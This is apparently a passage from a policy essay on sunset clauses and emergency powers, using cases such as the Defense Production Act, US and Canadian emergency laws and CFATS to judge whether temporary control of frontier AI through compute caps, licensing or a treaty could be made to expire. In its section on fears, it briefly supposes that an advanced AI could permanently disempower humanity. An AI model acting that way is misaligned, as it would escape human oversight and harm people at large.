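# What Makes Temporary Powers Expire, and Whether Temporary Control of AI Could Be Built the Same Way

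## Time-limited powers and temporary control of AI

A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law or power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Most statutes have no such date and stay in force until a later statute repeals them. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022), in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, trace the device in English statutes back to 1500 or earlier. They find that its heaviest recent use was in the counter-terrorism laws that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in the emergency laws of the COVID-19 pandemic. In both periods legislatures gave governments unusual powers in a hurry and with little information, and the end date was one of the terms. Some researchers and legislators now propose unusual powers over the development of advanced AI. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, most proposed limits on that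 development are also meant to end, because broad restrictions forgo benefits as well as avoiding risks. Whether it is reasonable to expect them to end depends on what makes temporary powers expire.

Suppose that after a bombing, a parliament passes a law allowing police to hold a terrorism suspect for thirty days without charge. The power takes effect on 1 January 2030 and ends on 31 December 2031. If parliament does nothing before then, police must go back to charging or releasing suspects within the period ordinary law allows. This is called default termination, because the power ends unless parliament votes to keep it. If the law instead kept the power in force until parliament voted to end it, that would be default continuation, and opponents would need both a majority and a place on the parliamentary timetable.

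Real statutes come in more varieties. The relevant part of the USA Patriot Act of 2001 provided that most of its sections "shall cease to have effect on December 31, 2005". Canada's Anti-Terrorism Act of the same year ended certain sections shortly after the close of 2006 unless both houses of parliament passed a resolution extending them. Both are examples of default termination, but the Canadian version made renewal easier, since passing a resolution takes much less work than passing a new statute. In the United Kingdom, a minister usually renews an expiring power by laying an order before parliament. Both houses must approve the order under the affirmative procedure. Under the negative procedure, it becomes law after a fixed period unless one house objects, so a power with an official expiry date can continue without a vote, which is effectively default continuation.

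One statute can combine expiry by default with continuation by default. According to Molloy and colleagues, the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 was to expire after two years, though ministers could change the date for particular provisions by regulation. Members of parliament debated a motion every six months to keep the temporary provisions, and the minister would have had to end them early only if the motion had been defeated.

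A duty to review a power differs from an expiry date, although people often speak of them together. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, a short guide to British practice, even counts an automatic trigger for review as one form of sunset clause. But if the detention law in the example only required a minister to publish a report after two years, police would keep the power even if the report found that they had abused it. A review can give lawmakers the information they need for a renewal vote, but it cannot end a power without one.

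### Four outcomes at the deadline

When the detention power reaches 31 December 2031, events can take four courses.

- Renewal: parliament votes before the deadline to extend the power for another two years, or makes it permanent, and police never stop using it.
- Lapse followed by re-enactment: the deadline passes without a vote, the power ends in law, and parliament passes it again in the spring.
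- Replacement by a similar power: parliament lets thirty-day detention go but gives police a close substitute, such as an order confining a suspect to his home for the same thirty days.
- Lasting lapse: the deadline passes, and neither the old power nor a close substitute comes back.

A temporary power fully expires only if it lapses lastingly, so that the state can no longer do to a person roughly what the temporary law allowed. After a renewal, the state can still do this, and after a re-enactment it can do so again following a gap of a few months. A replacement changes the name of the power and perhaps its severity, but the suspect remains confined without charge. Someone who counted every deadline that passed without a renewal vote as an expiry would include the re-enactment, and probably the replacement, and so overestimate how well sunset clauses work.

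The classification involves judgment. Home confinement is milder than a police cell, so one could reasonably call the change a partial success. There is also no natural point at which a lapse becomes lasting, since a legislature can revive a power many years later.

Renewing a temporary power is not always a failure. The legal scholar John Finn, whom Molloy and colleagues cite for the finding that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire, argued against judging sunset clauses by the number of repeals. He thought they work if they bring out information and force lawmakers to deliberate, and that an informed legislature will sometimes be right to keep a power. That standard is fair for lawmaking in general, but it is too weak for a power whose supporters won consent by promising that it would end. Proposals for temporary control of AI include that kind of promise.

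### Three forms of temporary AI regime

A temporary AI regime puts one national or international authority in control of the most advanced AI development for a limited time. It could be a single government-run project, a national licensing authority or a treaty.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines the first of these for the United States, without taking a position on its merit. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.) The government might not need to nationalize any company, because under the Defense Production Act the president can compel firms to accept national defense contracts and can direct the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If the government used these powers to take up the computing resources the project needed, it would in effect ban large-scale training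 everywhere else. Read literally, the Act appears to allow this, but it is disputed whether it would work without the approval of Congress or the courts. The idea has some official support, since in 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Under a national licensing authority, private companies would still develop AI, but they would need permission and face limits on the computing power they could use. Congress is considering several bills of this general type. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would let the regulator limit the growth of a company's AI capabilities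 or of the "inputs" to its development, a term broad enough to cover computing power.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and review procedures in place, and would also ban superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the ban would be permanent and the pause temporary. After the pause, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the agency would run a permit system with full access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, and its head could change the threshold for what counts as advanced. Regulators of this sort are normally permanent, and their powers are temporary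 only if the founding statute ends them on a set date or when a condition is met.

The third form is a treaty that caps training, the process by which a developer fits an AI model to data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The cap is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, whose training took about four times as many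 operations.

### Compute as the point of control

All three forms rely on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Developers also need data and algorithms, but these are files that anyone can copy, and governments have great trouble keeping them from spreading. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why they are suited to regulation. First, large-scale training takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Second, a government can physically deny someone a chip. Third, officials can measure computing power and set a numerical limit on it. Fourth, very few companies can make the chips.

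*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines for the most advanced form of chip lithography, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore follow nearly every new AI chip from the factory onward.

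A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, would take 10^9 seconds, or nearly 32 years, to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. A thousand such chips would take twelve days. Sixteen would take about two years, which helps explain why the draft allows a group of that size.

Chips already in private hands are harder to control than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A facility with sixteen H100s would be far below that size. The research group Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, located the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it could trace 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. Governments with intelligence services, informants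 and legal powers would do better, but they would need a much more thorough search than satellites provide. Tools for controlling chips through their own hardware are also at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes such control as feasible in principle and "unevenly mature in practice".

A compute cap also weakens over time because better algorithms and data let developers get more capable models from the same number of operations. A fixed cap therefore slows progress without stopping it, as Finke points out. An authority that wanted to hold capabilities steady would have to keep lowering the cap and inspect smaller and smaller sites. Its powers would then tend to grow during its term, when a temporary regime is supposed to be preparing to close.

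### Two fears

Supporters of these proposals fear that uncontrolled AI development could end in catastrophe. A modern AI model's behavior depends on hundreds of billions of numerical values set by an automated process, rather than on code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read the model's goals from these values or be sure how it will act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues argue that such a system could permanently disempower humanity once it far exceeded human ability, and that companies and countries racing one another will not stop to solve the problem first. Many specialists take the danger seriously but don't think it is the most likely outcome. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

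Others fear control of AI itself. A body that decides who may build the most powerful technology of its time, and that can inspect every large computer in a country or in the world, would have good reasons to keep itself in existence and unusual means of doing so. Sastry and colleagues, who favor governing compute, list the concentration of power among its risks. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects to central control in any form. He argues that it replaces market discovery with political choice and endangers competition, speech and freedom. He also argues that ordinary regulation and taxes can deal with the real concerns.

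A person can hold both fears at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates several futures for the risk that humans lose control of AI and for the risk of "bad lock-in", a lasting harmful order such as a stable global dictatorship. It rates a US national project high on both risks. Light regulation and an internationally coordinated halt are both rated medium for lock-in, but the risk of losing control is high under light regulation and low under a halt. By these ratings, the risks depend heavily on the form of the regime, and a halt need not carry a greater risk of lock-in than light regulation. The ratings are the judgments of two researchers at an institute that advocates a halt, and someone who distrusts international bodies would probably dispute the halt's medium rating for lock-in.

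A believable end date appeals both to people who fear catastrophe and to people who fear the controlling body. It helps the first group win support for strict limits from colleagues who would never accept permanent ones, and it assures the second that the body's power will run out. Sunset clauses have long served this purpose in security law, where commentators describe them as a way to get unpalatable bills through parliament. The legal scholars Antonios Kouroutakis and Sofia Ranchordás warn that such a clause can become "a clever political trap", in which a power approved for two years is kept for twenty.

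Temporary control of AI therefore depends on a believable end date. People who fear the controlling authority want a date that is hard to move, while people who fear the technology worry that the date will arrive before the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues think the necessary research could take decades. One response is a relaxation condition, a stated test that loosens or ends the limits once it is met. This ties the end of the limits to the level of danger, but it invites argument over whether the test has been met.

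Five features of law and politics might make an end date more believable. Under default termination, a power's supporters must win a new vote before each deadline. Narrow scope leaves fewer agencies and officials with a stake in renewal. An independent reviewer is a person or body outside the agency using the power, with legal access to its records and a duty to report. Such a reviewer can give lawmakers information the agency would prefer to withhold. Divided government, in which rival parties control different institutions, increases the number of veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to a renewal. Finally, when published figures show that officials have hardly used a power, its defenders have a harder time arguing that the country needs it.

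## How often time-limited powers end, and what the record can prove

Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, used several research methods to study temporary laws passed by the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. He reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* that most of the laws in the study had expired, contrary to the common assumption among legal scholars that legislatures keep renewing such laws. He takes this as a sign that temporary legislation may be a useful way to end policies.

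He also found that such laws had become much more common, rising from 3.49% of the legislation passed by the first Knesset, elected in 1949, to 15.41% under the nineteenth, elected in 2013. A later article, *Sunset Legislation in Israel during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describes another dramatic increase when legislators used temporary laws to deal with the virus.

Bar-Siman-Tov's summary covers temporary laws as a whole and gives no separate figure for security laws, whose expiry rate could be very different. Suppose a parliament has passed 100 temporary laws, of which 90 deal with matters such as taxes and farm subsidies and ten give powers to the police. If 80 of the ordinary laws end and parliament renews all ten police powers, then 80% of the temporary laws have expired, but none of the police powers have. John Finn's finding that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire is therefore compatible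 with the Israeli result. Some laws counted as expired may also have been replaced by close substitutes, so the proportion of lasting lapses may well be lower.

The Israeli study also casts doubt on many theorists' view of temporary laws as a tool of experimentalist governance, in which lawmakers try a policy for a few years, measure the results and then decide whether to keep it. Bar-Siman-Tov found a wide gap between this theory and what legislators do, so it seems a law can end without anyone having studied how it worked.

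### The dispute over security sunsets

In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, Berman (2013) argues that sunset clauses in American counter-terrorism law do the opposite of what their advocates hope. The advocates expect Congress to reconsider an emergency law once the crisis atmosphere has passed, and to correct whatever then seems unjustified. Berman finds that sunsets have not prompted this reconsideration, and she gives two causes.

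One problem is that advocates of sunset clauses make inaccurate assumptions about how the world will change between a law's passage and its sunset date. The thirty-day detention law imagined earlier shows how such an assumption can fail. If terrorists strike again before the 2031 deadline, members of parliament will be as frightened as when they passed the law. If there is no attack, the police can say that the power is working. Either way, a member who votes to end it risks being blamed for whatever happens next.

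The other cause is the president's outsized role in counter-terrorism policy. A renewal vote can correct a bad law only if Congress is able and willing to form its own view, but on counter-terrorism it tends to rely on the executive's account of the threat.

Berman also points out that legislators who insist on a sunset clause make an overzealous bill easier to pass. If the later review corrects nothing, the clause has helped to entrench the mistake it was meant to limit. She concludes that people concerned about civil liberties should reject the claim that sunset clauses are an effective answer. In *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) argue on grounds of legitimacy that lawmakers should not make a law temporary merely to overcome opposition to it.

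Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, agrees with Berman that the president dominates security policy, but considers sunsets a remedy. Courts usually defer to the executive on security, members of Congress avoid risky votes, presidents read their powers broadly and defend them, and secrecy hides how agencies use them. A sunset clause can't make courts less deferential, but Lauenroth argues that it eases the other three problems, mainly by changing how many votes Congress needs to keep or end a power.

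Congress can take away a permanent power only by passing a new statute, which the president will almost certainly veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2020, for example, Congress passed a resolution to withdraw American forces from unauthorized hostilities against Iran, and President Trump vetoed it. A power with an expiry date ends if Congress does nothing, so the president has nothing to veto. A majority in either house can refuse to renew it, and 41 senators may be enough, because ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes.

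The same arithmetic helps Congress amend a power. If a majority will renew an authorization for war only with a clause that excludes Iran, the president must accept the clause or lose the whole authorization. Lauenroth expects presidents who foresee such a vote to use their powers more carefully and be more open about them.

Lauenroth's main evidence comes from two powers with no expiry date. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorized military force against those responsible and those who had harbored them. It rejected broader wording from the White House, and several members said that the narrow list of targets would limit the president. Presidents later invoked the law nearly forty times, against groups in countries including Niger, Somalia and Yemen. In 2002 Congress authorized force against the threat posed by Iraq, and in 2020 the Trump administration cited that law to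 justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Lauenroth concludes that a time limit is far more effective than a limit on a power's purpose.

These cases show how far presidents can stretch a permanent power. They are weaker evidence that an expiry date would have stopped the presidents, since a Congress that broadly supported the campaigns might have renewed both laws on the president's terms. Lauenroth's example of a sunset working well is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a surveillance power that drew a public outcry over the FBI's misuse of it. He argues that its recurring deadlines produced real debate and a better statute. This directly answers Berman on reconsideration, but Congress renewed the power in April 2024, within hours of its deadline, and it did not lapse for longer than that until 2026.

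Lauenroth also rejects the charge that sunset clauses help overreaching laws pass, arguing that it mistakes correlation for cause. This is a fair point, because a national emergency can produce both a sweeping law and a demand for an end date, even if the end date wins the law no votes. The 2001 authorization had no sunset clause and passed the House with only one vote against it. A sunset clause matters more to a bill's passage when the vote is close, but we can't tell how often one has been decisive without knowing how legislators would have voted otherwise.

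### Two long-renewed powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 challenges Lauenroth's view that expiry dates keep powers narrow. Congress passed it during the Korean War so that American industry could supply the military, and a president might now use it to obtain computing resources for a government AI project. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that the Act has always had a sunset clause, though some of its provisions are exempt. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, counts at least 53 reauthorizations. The Act has lapsed at least twice in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025, and Congress revived it both times.

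Dozens of renewal votes did not stop presidents from finding new uses for the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine, clean energy and mineral production. By October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Trump administration was using the Act to put $42 million into a natural gas pipeline and had set aside up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants. The Energy Department said the money was for projects "deemed critical to national security". *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties have used under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

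The latest extension helps explain why. The Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. At the start of that month, U.S. Congress moved the date to 11 December 2026, where it now stands, with one sentence in a stopgap spending law, placed between a clause on food aid and another on fees for regulating toxic substances. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law passed by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. Those votes are very weak evidence of what members thought of the Act, because a member who wanted it to expire would have had to vote against funding the government. A separate bill would extend the Act by five years and change parts of it, which would give Congress more of an opportunity to reconsider it.

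The United Kingdom has renewed a much narrower power. Under the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011, the home secretary can impose restrictions, known as TPIMs, on the movements, contacts and finances of people suspected of involvement in terrorism, even if no court has convicted them. Parliament passed the Act on 14 December 2011 and set the powers to expire after five years, but let ministers continue them by order for up to five years at a time. Ministers did so in 2016 and 2021, and the present term ends on 13 December 2026. They have asked for another term. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026), published in October, lists a draft continuation order among the measures before Parliament.

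Very few people are subject to these restrictions. UK Parliament's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 September 2025 to 30 November 2025)* (2026) records two notices in force at the end of that period. Despite this low use, ministers had Parliament extend the power. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 counter terrorism and national security factsheet* explains that a new law broadened the definition of weapons in the TPIM Act in the year renewal fell due. Australian legislatures have also renewed such powers. Parliament of Tasmania's *Terrorism Legislation (Extension) Act 2025* (2025) moved the expiry of one police-powers law from 2025 to 2030.

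The rate of expiry depends on whether one counts statutes, powers or deadlines. The Defense Production Act, counted as one statute, is still in force after 76 years. But Congress let four of its seven original powers expire in 1953: the president's authority to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real-estate loans. Counting deadlines, Congress let major powers expire at one and kept or revived the remaining powers at about fifty. All three counts are correct, but they give very different impressions of how well the sunset clause worked.

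### What it means to predict expiry

A feature predicts expiry if powers that have it end more often than powers that lack it. Such a feature can help someone guess whether an existing power will end. The designer of an AI regime needs a stronger claim, that writing the feature into a law makes the law more likely to end. The historical record offers some support for claims that a feature predicts expiry, but much less for claims that it causes expiry.

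One difficulty is that people tend to choose their cases after they know the outcome. To find out why powers end, a researcher looks for what the powers that ended had in common. In an invented example, ten of 100 temporary powers lapsed for good, and eight of those ten had an independent reviewer. A researcher who studied only those ten would see what looks like strong evidence that reviewers help. The table adds the example's other 90 powers, which legislatures renewed.

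| | Lapsed for good | Renewed | Share that lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | 8 | 72 | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| No independent reviewer | 2 | 18 | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Reviewers made no difference here. Eight of the ten lapsed powers had a reviewer, but so did 80 of all 100 powers. The lapse rate was 10% with or without one. Suppose instead that only 12 of the renewed powers had a reviewer and 78 did not. Then 8 of the 20 powers with a reviewer would have lapsed (40%), against 2 of the 80 without (2.5%), and having a reviewer would strongly predict that a power lapsed. The ten lapsed powers are the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to look at the renewed powers to tell the cases apart.

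The same mistake can happen when someone tests a list of features. If they notice five features in the powers that famously ended, then check the list against those same powers, the list will pass. A fair test also has to look for powers that had the features but did not end, and powers that ended without them.

Even a complete table would leave much doubt, because lasting lapses of security powers are rare. In the invented example, one more lapse among the 20 powers without a reviewer would raise their rate from 10% to 15%, and one fewer would cut it to 5%. Deciding whether one successor law counts as a close substitute could therefore make reviewers look useful or harmful. Five yes-or-no features of a law can combine in 32 ways, so ten lapses could cover at most ten of those combinations.

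The features are also not independent of one another. When rival parties share control of a legislature, the opposition can demand a narrow power, a reviewer and an early deadline in exchange for its votes. If the power later ends, any of those features could be the reason, and so could the divided government that produced them. To learn which mattered, researchers would need cases in which a single feature was missing, and there may be very few.

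It is also possible that governments accept strict sunsets mainly for powers they can do without. A minister who considers a power essential will fight for a permanent law or an easy renewal procedure, but he may concede a hard deadline on a power that the police rarely use and no agency's budget depends on. Powers with hard deadlines would then end more often, but they would have been easy to end without one. If so, putting the same deadline on a power that its holders badly want would achieve much less than the record suggests. Authority over advanced AI would probably be such a power.

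The remaining method is to study particular decisions, such as whether legislators who voted against a renewal cited a reviewer's report, or whether a government gave up a power because it lacked the votes in one house. Comparisons within a single law are especially useful because they hold so much else constant. In 1953, the same Congress considered all seven powers in the Defense Production Act, so the deadline alone cannot explain why four lapsed and three survived. Price controls and limits on home loans directly affected millions of voters, while support for military suppliers had beneficiaries who wanted it to continue, and that difference may have mattered more. The deadline may still have been necessary, because it gave opponents of the four powers their opportunity. Such evidence can make it credible that a feature contributed to an expiry, but it does not show how likely the next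 power is to end.

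## Powers that end unless lawmakers vote to keep them

How well automatic expiry works depends on who must act to keep the power. American and Canadian emergency declarations both expire after a fixed period, but an American president can renew one alone, while a Canadian government needs both houses of parliament to agree.

### Two emergency laws

In 1973 a special US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force. The oldest was a bank emergency that President Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933, according to Becky Little's article for History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set rules for new ones.

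Under the Act, the president still declares an emergency alone. The declaration lets him use powers that Congress has written into other statutes, but gives him no others. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly 100 provisions that require only a declaration. One of them, in the Defense Production Act, waives limits on the president's authority to direct investment in industry.

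An emergency declared under the National Emergencies Act expires after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, which requires no vote. The Act originally let simple majorities in both houses end an emergency without the president's signature, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators. Despite the annual expiry date, an emergency that the president renews continues unless Congress acts to end it.

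About fifty national emergencies are now in effect. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put the number at 48 early in 2026, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows roughly the same number in June. About half of those had lasted more than ten years, and a dozen more than twenty. President Carter declared the oldest, over Iran, in November 1979. President Trump continued it for another year in a Federal Register notice (2025), explaining that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized".

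Renewal takes little effort. AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026) records five renewals on one day in January. In March 2026 the president continued the trade emergency he had used to impose global tariffs, a month after the Supreme Court struck them down.

The expiry date matters when a president loses interest in an emergency. The Brennan Center found no sign that anyone had continued or formally ended the 2009 emergency over H1N1 influenza, so it presumably expired after a year. The expiry date is much less useful to a Congress that disagrees with the president. In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution. The House tried to override the veto, but the vote of 248 to 181 was 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency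 by resolution in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already announced that he would end the emergency the following month.

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 also lets the government act before parliament votes. The cabinet can declare a public order emergency and use the extra powers at once, but within seven sitting days it must ask both houses of parliament to confirm the declaration. If either house refuses, the emergency ends that day. If both agree, it still expires 30 days after it began unless the government returns to parliament for an extension. Ten senators or twenty members of the House of Commons can also force a vote on ending it sooner.

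Justin Trudeau's government made the first declaration under this Act on 14 February 2022, after truckers and others protesting against COVID-19 rules had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The emergency measures allowed banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Police cleared the Ottawa protest over the following weekend, and on 21 February the House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151. The Senate began debating it the next day, but the government revoked it on 23 February, before the senators had voted.

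The 30-day limit never came into play, although this case is often told as a success for strict time limits. The protests were over, and that alone may explain the decision. The need for a Senate vote probably also mattered, because several senators had voiced doubts and ministers had to keep defending emergency powers they no longer needed. An American president in the same position could have let the declaration run for the rest of its year without anyone's approval.

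Canadian ministers also knew they would have to account for their actions. The Act requires the government to open an inquiry within 60 days of an emergency's end, and the report must reach parliament within 360 days. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, concluded with some reluctance in February 2023 that the government had met the legal test for a declaration. A Federal Court judge disagreed in January 2024. An inquiry held afterwards cannot end the emergency it examines, but it gives a government a reason to keep the next one short.

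### Rising majorities

A legislature can also require a larger majority for each renewal than for the last. The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed this in a 2004 article, *The Emergency Constitution*, and called it a "supermajoritarian escalator". South Africa's 1996 constitution already contained a simpler version in section 37.

| Stage | Ackerman's proposal | South Africa, section 37 |
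|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | A week or two | Up to 21 days |
| First vote | Simple majority, for two to three months | Majority of all members, for up to three months |
| Second vote | 60%, for two months | 60% of all members, for up to three months |
| Third vote | 70%, for two months | 60%, as before |
| Every later vote | 80%, for two months | 60%, as before |

A government that can count on 65% of the legislature would win the first two votes under Ackerman's rules and lose the third, so the emergency would end within about six months. Under section 37, the same government could renew the emergency indefinitely. This could realistically have happened in South Africa, where the African National Congress alone held more than 60% of the seats in the National Assembly until 2019. A fixed threshold protects the opposition only if the governing party has too few seats to meet it.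 With a threshold of 80%, just over a fifth of the members can end an emergency.

Spain's experience in 2020 suggests how much a higher threshold might change. The Spanish government can declare a "state of alarm" for 15 days, after which it needs a simple majority in the 350-seat lower house for each extension. The first extension of the COVID-19 lockdown won 321 votes in March. The second and third won 270 and 269, but the fourth, on 6 May, won only 178. The government narrowly won two more votes and let the state of alarm end on 21 June. If Spain had required 60% of the house (210 votes) from the second extension onward, the fourth would have failed and the emergency would have ended six weeks earlier. That assumes nobody would have behaved differently, but a government that needed 210 votes would surely have offered the opposition more.

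A high threshold lets a minority end a power that is still needed, or trade its votes for unrelated favors. Governments can also avoid the threshold by using a different law. For COVID-19, South Africa declared a "state of disaster" instead of a state of emergency, so section 37 never applied. It did so under an ordinary statute, the Disaster Management Act, which lets a minister extend the declaration a month at a time by publishing a notice. The state of disaster lasted from March 2020 to April 2022. A strict rule for one power may therefore achieve little if governments can get a similar power more easily.

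### The arithmetic of repeated votes

Frequent deadlines give a power's opponents more chances to end it. If each renewal passes with probability r, independently of the others, the power survives n renewals with probability r^n. For example, if r is 0.9 on either schedule, a power that comes up for renewal once, after five years, has a 90% chance of surviving, while one that comes up every year has a 0.9^5, or about 59%, chance of surviving all five votes.

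The weak point is the assumption that the votes are independent. The same members usually vote each time, on much the same evidence, and a member who supported a power last year will probably support it again. In an extreme case, 90 out of 100 powers have firm majorities behind them and the other ten have none. A power picked at random still has a 90% chance of passing its first vote, but the ten unpopular powers all fail that vote and the other 90 pass all five. Annual voting therefore ends the same ten powers as a single vote after five years would, but four years sooner. Real legislatures probably fall between this case and full independence, so the survival rate would be between 59% and 90%.

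How often lawmakers vote can also change r. They have more reason to look closely at a power that comes up every five years than at one they approved last month. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020) reviewed the COVID-19 emergency orders of nearly 60 democracies and found that more than 90% had an end date, mostly between 15 days and three months away. By June 2020, only a few months into the pandemic, virtually all of those governments had extended their orders, and New Zealand had done so at least seven times.

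The Defense Production Act shows how high r can be. If each of its 53 or more reauthorizations had independently had a 90% chance of passing, the Act would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting this long. For an even chance, r would have had to be nearly 99%. The Act was chosen as an example because it survived, so it is weak evidence about the typical power, but it shows that dozens of deadlines need not add up to much risk of expiring.

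A government that tires of frequent votes may also try to hold fewer of them. When Spain declared another nationwide state of alarm in October 2020, the government asked the lower house for a single six-month extension instead of returning to fortnightly votes, and got it. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled its length unconstitutional, but only after the extension had ended. A law that relies on annual votes therefore needs a firm limit on how long each renewal can last. Letting several bodies each block a renewal may also help, since that lowers r at every vote.

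### Useful laws that lapse

Default termination can also end laws that nearly everyone wants. In 2007 the United States began regulating security at chemical plants under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS. About 3,200 plants with especially dangerous chemicals had to meet 18 standards covering areas such as fencing, access and cybersecurity, and inspectors checked compliance. The rules also required that workers with access to sensitive areas be vetted against the federal terrorist watchlist.

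Congress extended the program four times, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. The Senate was about to leave for the summer, so the bill could pass in time only if no senator objected. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported, and the program expired on 28 July.

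The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) quotes Paul's complaint that the CFATS rules burdened businesses and duplicated other programs. Government auditors had found some duplication in six of the eight federal programs they compared with CFATS. But the Senate never voted on whether these problems outweighed the program's benefits. Because the calendar was full, one member's objection was enough to end the program, just as one country's veto can end the mandate of some international bodies.

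The border emergency continued in 2019 even though 248 members of the House opposed it, because ending it required Congress to act. In 2023, a power that 409 members supported expired because keeping it required a new vote by Congress. Neither outcome is much evidence of how popular the power was.

Four months after CFATS lapsed, the official in charge of the program wrote that her agency had been inspecting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them (Murray, 2023, *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*). It had also been vetting about 9,000 names a month. The agency was campaigning to restore the program, so it had reason to stress the dangers, but the inspections and vetting did stop.

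The program was still lapsed three years later, in September 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on it. GAO's *Chemical Security* reports that the agency can no longer require plants to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or fix the problems they find. The agency offers voluntary help instead, but it has cut most of its on-site assessments, as the number of active staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in a year. Companies cannot search the terrorist watchlist themselves, and GAO recommended that the agency find a way to vet workers voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security did not agree.

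It is hard to say how much safety the country has lost, because the agency has never assessed how the lapse affected security and no longer keeps its old inspection data in a form that GAO could use. The vetting program checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. Even this low rate may justify a program that cost about $500,000 a year, because a single insider could do enormous damage at a chemical plant.

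The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies from some lawsuits and from antitrust liability when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. Companies must remove personal information before sharing. According to Lawfare (2025), the law's powers worried enough people that Congress gave it a sunset clause, which took effect after ten years.

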